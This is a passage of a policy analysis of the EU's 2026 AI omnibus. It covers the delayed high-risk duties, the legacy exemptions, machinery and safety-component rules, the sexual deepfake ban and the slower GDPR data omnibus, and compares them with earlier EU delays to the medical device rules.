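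The original clause set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, even though the duties for Annex I systems were to start a year later. The amended clause instead uses the date on which the duties apply, which for Annex I systems is most naturally read as 2 August 2028. On that reading, the cut-off for these systems moves by two years, although their duties are delayed by only one. An AI component in a medical scanner that first went on sale in March 2027 would originally have had to comply from August 2027, but under the amended clause it may never have to.

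Recital 39 also resolves an ambiguity in the companies' favour. In EU product law, new rules normally apply to each individual unit sold after they take effect, even if the model is old. One could have read the original clause the same way, as protecting only copies already sold. Under the recital, the exemption instead depends on when the model was first sold. The recital presents this as a clarification. The change has a practical justification, since customers would find it odd if two copies of the same software came under different rules, but it also makes the exemption much more valuable.

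How long the exemption lasts in practice depends on what counts as a significant change. The AI Act's original recitals equate this with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider had not planned for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Correcting a small error would probably not qualify, but replacing the underlying model might. Most AI software changes quickly, and few companies will want to sell a 2027 hiring tool in 2032, but medical equipment and industrial products stay on sale for longer. The clause also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements, because these could trigger the full set of duties.

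Systems meant for public authorities are the exception, because the omnibus kept their 2030 deadline. A system for assessing benefit claims that first goes on sale in October 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for less than three years. The people it assesses are better protected in the long run than applicants for private-sector jobs.

The Commission's claim that the same systems would face the same requirements is true of the categories on the high-risk list, but some individual systems that would have had to comply under the old dates may now never have to. Nobody knows how many, because the Commission did not estimate how many high-risk systems companies launch each year.

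Data protection and discrimination laws still let a rejected applicant complain, but they do not require the provider to look for the problem before selling the tool.

The law treats content generators more strictly. Older ones had to start marking their output after four extra months. Parliament and the Council could also have set a final date for older hiring tools, perhaps a few years after the duties began, as they did for systems used by public authorities. This would have spared companies an abrupt deadline while still ending the exemption.

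### Reactions to the delay

Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that European banks welcomed the extra time. Banks have an interest in the delay because credit scoring is on the Annex III list, and they already answer to several regulators. DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Offer Financial Services More Time, Not Less Responsibility*, a trade press article, recommended that banks use the delay to fit the AI Act into the rules they already follow on data protection, digital resilience and the supervision of risk models. If banks did this, the delay would have a real benefit.

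Technology companies were positive too, though some warned customers not to relax. Levent Ergin of Informatica said in ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* that the changes "shouldn't detract from the need for better AI governance". Informatica sells data management software, so it has a commercial reason to give that advice. Companies will decide whether to prepare, or to wait in case the EU moves the deadline again, partly based on what they learned from earlier postponements.

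Raposo thinks the delay did too little for companies. In her view, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and its main faults are in its design rather than its timetable. For example, the standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits a hospital may be nearly meaningless for a school. Moving the deadline also does not clarify whether a start-up needs one conformity assessment or several. The continuing uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time".

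Raposo is also sceptical about the sandboxes. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief or similar reward for inviting an authority to supervise it. The omnibus adds an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office, with priority for smaller firms. Raposo calls this "a real answer to a real problem" but doubts that the authorities involved know how they are supposed to share the supervision. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit organisation, wrote that the omnibus might have made matters more complicated.

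Raposo's argument is strongest where the text of the law is the problem. The draft on risk management supports her, since its drafters chose not to define acceptable risk and more time will not produce a definition. She is less convincing when she suggests that providers may still be waiting for standards when the new deadline arrives. Some may be, but the first standard gained legal effect six weeks after her essay appeared, and several others had reached the draft stage. Her view that the requirements are excessive is hard to test, because no provider has yet had to meet them.

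Nine rights groups, including Amnesty International, Access Now and EDRi, object to the delay for the opposite reason. In their joint analysis, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, they argue that the law "should not have happened" because AI systems are already in use in workplaces, schools, policing and migration control, and companies can now sell harmful ones for longer without the full safeguards. The legacy clause strengthens their case, because some of those systems will remain exempt after the delay ends.

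The groups wanted the Commission to keep the original date and support companies with guidance, resources and faster work on the standards. This might have worked for employers and other users of AI systems, who need standards less than providers do. It would have worked for providers only if the guidance came early enough to build into a product, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which products were high-risk.

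## Rules written during the negotiations on machinery, safety components and sexual deepfakes

Parliament and the Council added several rules to the AI omnibus that the Commission had not proposed, so the Commission's staff analysis did not cover them. Three of these rules reduce manufacturers' obligations under the AI Act. Another bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

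The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a leaked negotiating paper dated 17 April, has a four-column table that compares the Commission's proposal, the positions of Parliament and the Council, and the draft compromise.

| Rule | Parliament, March 2026 | Council, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product laws in Section A of Annex I** | Move all to Section B | No change | Only machinery moves |
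| **Definition of a safety component** | Narrow it | No change | Narrowed, with an exception |
| **Power to limit AI Act duties where product law protects equally well** | Not included | Not included | Added |
| **Sexual images of real people without consent** | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| **Child sexual abuse material** | No separate ban | Ban | Ban |

Cyprus, as chair of the Council, proposed the power to limit duties in April, after both institutions had settled their positions. The machinery change also came late. In mid-April the bill's title still listed only two laws to amend, the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation. The adopted version adds the 2023 machinery regulation.

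### The dispute that nearly stopped the bill

Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, to Section B, which already lists the laws on cars and aircraft. Hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to products under Section B. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site.

Cyprus reported "no support in the Council" for this. It warned that whole sectors would be "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future, and that the standards might be delayed further. The warning was probably too strong for some products. Parliament's text on diagnostic devices, for example, would have made the AI Act's core technical requirements part of the device law straight away, but not the duties of the hospitals and laboratories that use the devices.

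By late April the negotiators had agreed on the new dates for the high-risk duties. But 12 hours of talks on 28 April ended without a deal, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). *AI Act Omnibus*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, attributes the failure to the overlap between the AI Act and product safety law. A change that the Commission had never proposed was now holding up the postponement, the most urgent part of the bill.

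On 5 May a source close to the talks still described the move from Section A to Section B as the main open issue (Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*). The negotiators emerged with a deal at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May, according to the news service Table.Briefings. They had agreed to move only machinery to Section B. In its April paper, less than three weeks earlier, Cyprus had listed such a move as the most far-reaching of four compromise options and had named machinery only as an example of a law that could move.

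### What the move means for machinery

The AI Act's technical requirements, and its duties for companies that make, sell or use AI, will no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one. The parts that still apply are mainly the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing, and some final provisions.

In return, the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power granted by Parliament and the Council. The acts must reflect the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for other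 Annex I products.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the law, sums up the change as "The protection is not dropped, it is relocated." This will be true if the Commission does its work well and on time. In Section A, the duties would have started automatically in August 2028. Now they will start only if the Commission has written them by then. Parliament and the Council provided no fallback if the Commission is late. They also set no earlier deadline for adopting the rules, so manufacturers may not see the final text until shortly before they must comply.

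The list of AI Act duties that the Commission must carry over also omits some duties of employers. Under the Act, an employer that used a high-risk machine would have had to put competent people in charge of it and tell workers about it beforehand. The practical loss may be modest, since workplace safety law already requires employers to train people who use dangerous equipment.

Manufacturers' main argument is that two laws should not regulate the same machine. They already have to assess its risks, document its design and show that it is safe. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls it "both feasible and preferable" to build AI requirements into each sector's law. *Omnibus agreement how the EU AI Act changes*, by the law firm Linklaters, also welcomes the changes for machinery.

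This argument is convincing where both laws require much the same work. But the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine their paperwork and cover AI risks in their existing procedures. According to the Council of the European Union, companies were not using these provisions because they were unsure how to apply them. The Commission could address that with guidelines, which the omnibus requires by August 2027 anyway, but lawmakers did not wait to see whether the guidelines would be enough.

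Trade unions worry about accidents like the one described in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), in which a forklift does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. Without a record of what happened, the driver cannot show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's rules on logs and data quality address this kind of problem.

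Ståhl and Romani say the move leaves workers in a "two-year limbo" until August 2028. The machinery deal is only partly responsible for this, because the omnibus postponed the duties for all Annex I products until then. The deal adds uncertainty about what will happen on that date. Ståhl and Romani's argument that standards can't replace law is stronger. Until the machinery regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply, but before the new requirements apply, they can choose not to use them.

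Raposo's Verfassungsblog essay calls the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". This may be fair for makers of hiring software, who got more time but face nearly the same requirements. It is harder to accept for machinery, where the Commission still has to write the rules that will replace the AI Act's.

### What counts as a safety component

AI built into a product is usually high-risk only if it is a safety component, so the definition of that term affects how many products face the high-risk duties. The original definition covered any component whose failure endangers people or property, or that "fulfils a safety function", a term it left undefined.

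Cyprus told the other governments that a new definition should "clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk", but did not estimate by how many. The European Parliament and the Council instead stress the need for clarity in the recitals of the final law, although they also write that the old definition risked covering too much.

Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, performance, convenience or quality control. However, Article 6(1b) still covers such AI if its failure would endanger health and safety.

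A building's lifts might use two AI systems. One predicts where people will be waiting and sends empty lifts there. If it fails, people wait longer, so it is not a safety component. The other detects someone in the doorway and stops the doors from closing, which makes it a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

Software that adjusts the speed of an industrial saw to save energy counts as a safety component if a fault could make the blade run dangerously fast, even if the manufacturer calls it a performance feature. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidelines also state that a label such as "performance optimiser" does not prevent this classification if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard.

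The new definition therefore cuts less than Cyprus's description suggests, because it keeps the original law's test of what happens if the AI fails. Parliament had proposed a weaker version, which would have excluded such functions unless their failure would "directly" create risks, but the final law leaves out the word "directly".

The treatment of property damage is less clear. The general definition still includes it, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Software that makes a warehouse robot faster would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules if it could damage goods but not hurt anyone. Yet Paul, Weiss reports that the draft guidelines treat a danger to property as sufficient. The Commission should resolve this in the final guidelines so that manufacturers know whether the high-risk rules apply to them.

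Article 6(1c) covers products that need an independent check for reasons unrelated to health or safety. For example, a wireless speaker might need one solely because it could interfere with radio signals. That check no longer makes the AI in the speaker high-risk.

Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking. The present wording does not exclude it, because the purpose of an emergency brake is to prevent harm.

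### Duties the Commission can limit later

Eleven product laws remain in Section A. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit specific AI Act duties for AI covered by one of these laws if that law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The limit must not lower the AI Act's overall level of protection.

For example, medical device law may already require manufacturers to manage risks to patients as thoroughly as Article 9 of the AI Act does. The Commission could then exempt them from all or part of Article 9. If medical device law did not address biased training data, Article 10 would still apply.

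This approach is more careful than the one Parliament and the Council took for machinery. The Commission has to compare the two laws duty by duty, and can limit an AI Act duty only if it finds equivalent protection. For machinery, the legislators removed the AI Act's duties first and left the Commission to write equivalent ones later. Cyprus had offered Article 2(13) as a "less disruptive" alternative to moving laws into Section B, but Parliament ended up with both.

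The power also grew during the talks. In the April draft it covered only the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The final version adds Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management, correcting faulty systems, and the duties of importers and distributors. The April draft would have let the Commission act when it saw fit, but the final version requires it to adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start. The deadline gives manufacturers more notice but also pressures the Commission to find duties it can limit.

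Democratic oversight improved with the move to delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block. Cyprus had originally proposed implementing acts, which officials from the member states check and Parliament cannot veto. For the machinery rules, Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two.

Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject a delegated act, not amend it. This veto works better for acts under Article 2(13) than for those on machinery. If Parliament rejects an Article 2(13) act because it limits too many of the AI Act's duties, those duties remain in force. If it rejects machinery rules because they are too weak, machines will have no dedicated rules for high-risk AI until the Commission tries again, so Parliament may prefer to accept weak rules.

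In 2016, the Commission promised to assess the effects of important initiatives, including delegated acts. It could therefore still compare the costs and benefits of its options for machinery before it adopts the rules, but by then it can no longer consider leaving machinery in Section A.

### The proposal to move medical devices

Medical devices may follow machinery into Section B. In December 2025, a month after proposing the AI omnibus, the Commission presented a health package, COM(2025) 1023, that would move medical devices and diagnostic tests from Section A to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE said the proposal reflected "sustained industry advocacy" and called it a "clear precedent" for other products.

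The timing weakens the Commission's claim that the AI omnibus offered no meaningful options to compare, because four weeks later the Commission proposed a very different way of applying the AI Act to an entire sector. Whether AI in a medical scanner should come under the AI Act or under device law is the kind of choice an impact assessment should examine.

Parliament's March position on the omnibus would have moved medical devices out of Section A immediately. The final law left them there, so they will move only if Parliament and the Council also pass the change in the separate health bill. Until that is settled, a company designing a scanner for 2028 has to plan without knowing whether it will face all the AI Act's duties, a shorter list under Article 2(13), or requirements that apply mainly through device law.

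### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The new ban shows that the same fast procedure can also tighten the AI Act. It responds to "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, and to the public outrage about them that Linklaters describes. In early 2026 much of the anger was about Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images such as those Grok generated.

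The Commission's proposal predated this scandal and contained no such ban. By March, Parliament and the Council each had a version. Parliament's covered realistic images and videos of identifiable people. The Council's also covered audio and had a separate ban on child sexual abuse material. The separate ban mattered because a rule limited to identifiable people would not cover abuse images of invented children. Michael McNamara, who negotiated for Parliament, called the nudifier ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a European Parliament press release.

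A provider breaks the final rule in either of two situations:

- **It intends the system to generate such material.** An app that advertises "undressing" people in photos is the obvious example.
- **It fails to prevent a foreseeable result.** Users can repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. An ordinary image generator with no filter could break the rule in this way.

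Organisations that use AI break the ban only if they use it to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home does not breach this ban, though criminal law may still apply. The ban mainly targets the companies that supply the tools, whose decisions can each affect millions of users.

The ban applies from 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Council had wanted. Companies that break it risk the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

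Commentators differed in how much weight they gave the ban. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, a critical report on the May deal, put the looser duties for industry in the headline and presented the ban as an addition. Paul, Weiss saw few meaningful changes apart from the ban, and noted that it increases the liability risk for technology companies.

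Parliament had wanted "effective" safety measures, while the final law requires "reasonable and adequate" ones. According to the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. Some flexibility is sensible because providers can't guarantee that no user will ever get around a filter, but authorities will have to decide how often measures can fail and still count as adequate.

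The ban will probably work better against online services than against open models that people run on their own computers. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block prompts and update its filters, but a developer can do much less once people have downloaded its model. The recitals therefore require only corrections that are reasonable for the way the provider released the system.

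Drafting at speed left a problem with medical use. Article 5 requires the explicit consent of the person shown, which an unconscious patient can't give. The legislators therefore wrote in a recital that the ban does not prevent doctors from using such images in an emergency. This exception belonged in Article 5, because a recital is a weak basis for an exception that the article itself doesn't contain.

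The April draft of the recitals already mentioned virtual try-on apps as a lawful use. The final version adds mammograms, anatomical simulations and safety testing of AI systems. The drafters were evidently still finding legitimate uses that the ban might prohibit. An impact assessment could have identified these uses earlier and examined what small developers can realistically do to prevent misuse.

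The case for acting without one was still stronger for sexual deepfakes than for machinery. Deepfakes were already harming people, and a separate bill would probably have made victims wait longer for protection. Machinery makers faced no AI Act duties until August 2028, so legislators had time to compare the two laws before deciding which should apply.

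## The companion bill on data protection and its slower passage

The Commission proposed the data omnibus on the same day as the AI omnibus. It published a single staff working document covering both bills and published no impact assessment. But the data omnibus mostly amends laws that companies already follow, so no major new duties would start if negotiations took a long time. In early December 2026, more than four months after the AI omnibus took effect, Parliament had still not settled its position on the data omnibus.

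The data omnibus would repeal four EU laws and amend seven others. The most important of the seven is the GDPR, which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The bill would also change the rules on cookies, set up a single EU portal for reporting cyber incidents and merge several laws on data sharing into one.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) calls its changes "a set of technical amendments", and some of them are. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to tell the authorities about a data breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk. The data protection authorities welcomed this, saying in the EDPB press release *Digital Omnibus* that it would save organisations a lot of work without affecting people's protection.

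### What counts as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so changing the definition of that term changes where the law applies. The dispute concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises its patient records, keeps the list that links codes to names, and sends the coded records to a software company. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients, so it would have no obligations to those patients under the GDPR.

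The Commission said it was writing a court ruling into the law. Rijo notes that in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another. For the software company in this example, the proposal may therefore be close to current law.

The difference appears when the company passes the records on, for instance to a data broker that can identify the patients. According to *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), the court's case law then makes the records personal data for the broker and, indirectly, for the software company. The proposal would make them personal data only for the broker. The two data protection bodies warned that companies might outsource some of their activities just to escape the GDPR. They "strongly urge[d]" Parliament and the Council to reject the new definition, which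 in their view went far beyond a technical amendment.

The proposed change to the definition of personal data is only three sentences long, but it would determine whether people have any GDPR rights against some of the companies that hold their data. It could also affect other laws that use the same definition, such as the law on police data.

The Commission also wanted the power to specify, in implementing acts, how to tell when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The EDPB and EDPS objected that independent authorities and the courts should decide this. They regretted the lack of a full impact assessment and thought the Commission had paid too little attention to how some of its changes could harm people's rights.

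### Training AI on personal data

A company needs a legal basis under the GDPR to use personal data. One such basis is "legitimate interest", which does not require people's consent. The company must have a legitimate purpose, need the data for it, and check that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The Commission proposed a new article confirming that companies may use this basis to develop and operate AI. People would get an unconditional right to object to this use of their data.

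The EDPB and EDPS considered the article unnecessary, because the EDPB had already said in December 2024 that legitimate interest can cover AI in some cases. If legislators keep the article, the two bodies want it to state clearly that companies must still carry out the full legitimate interest test. They also want companies to tell people about the right to object well before using their data, where possible, because removing someone's data from a trained model can be hard.

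Some criticism came from lawyers who advise businesses. Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster said the proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

The bill would also create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training material by accident, such as remarks about someone's health in text collected from the internet. The EDPB and EDPS accept that developers can't always avoid this. They want the law to limit the exception to data included by accident, so that it doesn't cover what users type into a chatbot. The AI omnibus has a different exception, which lets companies deliberately use sensitive data to correct bias.

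### Eleven months to a Council position

National governments opposed the new definition of personal data from February 2026 but kept arguing about the rest of the bill. The Council planned to vote on its position on 29 June, the day it approved the AI omnibus. It postponed the vote because governments disagreed about the content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October.

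| | Commission's proposal | EDPB and EDPS | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition of personal data** | Narrow it | Keep the current one | Keep the current one |
| **Rules on pseudonymised data** | Commission sets criteria later | Delete this power | New rules, with guidance from the EDPB |
| **Legitimate interest for AI** | Confirm it in a new article | Unnecessary, but clarify it if kept | Confirm it in a new article |
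| **Cookie choices** | Websites must respect a setting in the browser | Support in principle | Reject, but allow more cookies without consent |

The browser setting was the only part of the bill that civil society groups welcomed, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The setting would have let people state their choice once instead of clicking through a banner on every website. Germany and France opposed it because they feared it would harm European businesses.

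Germany still voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia. Government sources told Rudl that Germany had wanted, among other things, an advance impact assessment of the cookie changes. The Commission's estimate that fewer cookie banners would save €820 million a year was based on its own proposal, and the Council has now replaced a central part of that proposal.

The Council's article on AI has drawn the harshest criticism. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group says the text assumes that a company's interest prevails whenever the company uses personal data "in the context of AI". Rudl more cautiously says the article allows AI training if the company has a legitimate interest, with a right to object.

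The article changes little if companies still have to weigh their interests against other people's, but people lose most of their protection if the law settles that balance in advance. noyb says the Council merely refers to the GDPR's existing right to object, which applies only in certain cases. That would be weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed.

noyb also writes that Germany supported the change, which seems to contradict the reported vote. Both could be true if Germany backed the article on AI but opposed the text as a whole.

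Business groups are unhappy for the opposite reason. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, says in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the bill has taken a step in completely the wrong direction as the Council backs away from simplifying the GDPR. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon doubts that the original bill would have simplified much, finding a few provisions that simplify the rules and more that would work against the Commission's own aims.

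In Parliament, the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the bill. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies alone, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and trilogues can begin only after that.

### How much the deadline explains

If Parliament and the Council had not agreed on the AI omnibus, the Annex III duties would have started in August 2026 without the standards in place. If they never agree on the data omnibus, companies will keep following the GDPR as they do now, so a government that dislikes part of that bill can withhold its agreement for months with little consequence.

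Procedure explains little of the difference in speed between the two bills. The Commission presented the data omnibus to the Council's Antici Group on simplification two days after proposing it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The same group handled the AI omnibus. The EDPB and EDPS received both bills on the same day and gave their opinions on the two bills three weeks apart.

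Negotiators also broke the deadlock faster on the AI bill. Talks collapsed on 28 April, and negotiators reached a deal nine days later. The Council put off its June vote on the data omnibus and then took almost four months to agree. The comparison is rough because the AI dispute was between Parliament and the Council, while the data dispute was among governments, but the difference is what one would expect if the deadline mattered.

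The data omnibus's content also slowed its passage. The AI omnibus originally amended two laws, while the data omnibus affects eleven and reopens the basic concept of data protection law. The second bill in Omnibus I also had no urgent deadline once the separate delay had passed, but Parliament and the Council finished it in a year because both wanted large cuts. On the data omnibus, governments disagreed with the Commission and with each other.

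The AI omnibus was probably finished by July mainly because of its deadline, and the data omnibus probably missed its June vote mainly because of disputes over its content. Comparing only these two bills can't confirm this, since they differ in both urgency and controversy. The Commission also chose how to divide the changes between them. If it gave the AI Act its own bill so that privacy disputes would not delay the new dates, the urgent bill was always likely to be the less controversial one.

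The slower bill did not get better scrutiny in every way, either. By February, about three months after the proposal, a leaked Council draft had dropped the new definition of personal data. Cyprus, then chairing the Council, had already restored registration to the AI omnibus in its first compromise text in January. The Council spotted both problems within months, with help from the data protection bodies.

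The extra time helped slower contributors. The European Economic and Social Committee's opinions of 18 March 2026 came five days after the Council's position on the AI omnibus, too late to inform it, but seven months before the Council's position on the data omnibus.

Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) reported in November on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the data omnibus would weaken employees' rights. One issue is the right to get a copy of one's data, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work. The Commission wants to let companies refuse requests they consider abusive, and its wording links abuse to using the right for purposes other than data protection. Parliament can still take the study into account, whereas a similar study of the AI omnibus would have appeared months after the final vote on that bill.

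Despite the extra time, the Commission has not produced an impact assessment, though it could probably have almost finished one by now if it had started when it proposed the bill.

### Could the Digital Fitness Check reopen the AI Act?

The Commission calls the two digital bills a "first step". The second step is the Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together. Its public consultation ran from 19 November 2025 to 11 March 2026, according to *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, an article from SCL, a technology law society.

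The review covers the digital rules' combined cost to companies, whether the rules are consistent with one another, and how well they support the EU's competitiveness. The European Commission plans to first map how the rules affect strategic industries, then examine shared definitions and how authorities supervise compliance. It intends to propose "further adjustments" in the second half of its term, which begins around mid-2027.

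The AI Act may require a bank that uses AI to score borrowers to assess the effects on their rights, while the GDPR may require it to assess the risks to their data. In *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues (2026) suggest letting compliance with one such duty count towards another, or combining the procedures. They argue that the problem is poor coordination between laws, which deregulation will not solve. Amending the AI Act in this way could make it easier to follow without weakening it.

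The Commission could also use the Fitness Check to propose more cuts or another delay. It has not announced either, but the timing is worrying because its evaluation of the AI Act is not due until 2029. Any changes from the Fitness Check in 2027 or 2028 would come before that evaluation, so the Commission would again be amending high-risk rules with little or no experience of how they work. It could also propose changes before the Fitness Check is finished, as it did with its proposal to move medical devices into Section B.

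A bill that took as long as the AI omnibus would have to be proposed by about the end of March 2027 to change the Annex III date of 2 December 2027. That is before the second half of the Commission's term, so changes of this kind would more likely come in time for the Annex I duties in August 2028. A short bill that only moved dates could be proposed much later. The sustainability delay took seven weeks from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission could propose another postponement as late as mid-October 2027, when companies should be almost ready to comply.

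## What followed earlier postponements for medical devices and deforestation

Earlier EU postponements can help a company judge whether the AI Act's new deadlines will hold. The EU has postponed parts of its medical device rules and its deforestation law more than once. It kept the device requirements in full through the delays, although the Commission now wants to relax them. It eased the deforestation requirements when it delayed that law a second time.

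### Two delays for medical devices

In 2017, after several safety crises, the EU replaced its directives on medical devices with two stricter regulations. One covers devices such as pacemakers and X-ray machines, and the other covers diagnostic products such as HIV tests. Both require stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of the notified bodies that check products before sale.

The main medical device regulation was due to apply from 26 May 2020. A month beforehand, Parliament and Council postponed it to 26 May 2021 because of the pandemic. Hospitals urgently needed masks, gloves and intensive care equipment, and authorities and manufacturers had little time for a complicated new law. *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) changed the dates and the rules for emergency exemptions but otherwise left manufacturers' duties unchanged.

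The extra year did little to ease the shortage of notified bodies. The law firm Sidley (2020) predicted that it would "likely not create much, if any, extra capacity". Parliament and Council kept May 2024 as the last date for selling devices approved under the old directives, so manufacturers had three years after the start date, instead of four, to replace their old certificates.

By October 2022 it was clear that most of them would miss the deadline. According to the European Commission, notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates under the new regulation, while 21,376 old ones were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. At that pace, they would have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, a third of the number expiring. There were only 36 notified bodies, and approving a new one had taken 842 days on average.

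Manufacturers were also part of the problem. They had filed 8,120 applications, far fewer than the number of certificates about to expire. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some applications may have been for new devices and manufacturers planned to retire some old ones. But the Commission said that many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, were not ready.

Healthcare professionals were reporting an imminent risk of medical device shortages, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023). On 6 January 2023, the Commission proposed a longer transition period, which took effect on 20 March. Makers of higher-risk devices, including many implants, now have until the end of 2027 to replace their old certificates, and makers of other devices have until the end of 2028. The EU separately extended the transition for diagnostic products in 2022, because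 of the pandemic, and again in 2024.

The Commission skipped the impact assessment for the 2023 medical device extension, as it later did for the AI omnibus. It said the matter was urgent and the bill did not change the substance of the rules. This argument was stronger than the similar one it made for the AI omnibus, because the device bill was almost entirely about transition periods.

### Extra time only for manufacturers that had started

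The 2023 extension came with conditions. To keep selling an old device after May 2024, a manufacturer had to:

- keep the device in line with the old directive, without significant changes to its design or purpose;
- make sure it posed no unacceptable risk to health or safety;
- have a quality management system in place and apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024;
- sign an agreement with the notified body by 26 September 2024.

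A manufacturer that had done nothing by May 2024 got no extra time.

Unlike the device extension, the AI omnibus gives providers of hiring tools another 16 months whether or not they have started to prepare. Under the device extension, manufacturers must also get a new certificate for an old device by 2027 or 2028 to keep placing units on the market. The AI Act's legacy clause sets no such deadline for old hiring tools whose design stays the same.

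Patients also had more protection during the medical device delay than job applicants screened by AI do now. Old devices still had to comply with the previous directives, and notified bodies continued to monitor them. The AI Act's high-risk rules replaced no earlier AI law that could apply in the meantime.

AI products that need an independent check could face delays similar to those for medical devices. If it took 842 days to approve a notified body under the AI Act, one that applied in early December 2026 would be ready in March 2029, almost eight months after the duties start for Annex I systems. Approval could well be faster, because many of these bodies already check products under other EU laws and the omnibus lets them use a single application procedure. But the Commission and member states can't assume that 20 months will be enough.

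### The plan to relax the device rules

The law firm A&O Shearman says in *Medical devices* that the repeated extensions were not "sufficient to tackle the remaining challenges". In 2024 the Commission began an evaluation that the law did not require until May 2027.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that the new rules had improved safety requirements and oversight. It also found that the costs were disproportionate, particularly for small firms and makers of niche devices, and that fewer devices were available. The data did not allow a full comparison of costs and benefits.

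On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the rules. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, written because the changes would apply in Northern Ireland, describes the main ones. Certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, though notified bodies would still carry out periodic checks. Some software and reusable surgical instruments would move to a lower risk class. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report the less severe kinds of serious incident. The bill would also add a few duties, such as explaining why a device is for single use only.

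Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. That day TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks and have an interest in keeping them.

The UK government expects the EU to adopt the revision in the second quarter of 2027. If it does, makers of higher-risk devices who are still working towards the end-of-2027 deadline could learn a few months beforehand that some of the duties will be lighter.

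Even so, the Commission had more experience to draw on than it did for the 2025 sustainability package or the AI omnibus. The main device regulation had applied to new devices for three and a half years by the end of the evaluation period.

### Two delays for the deforestation law

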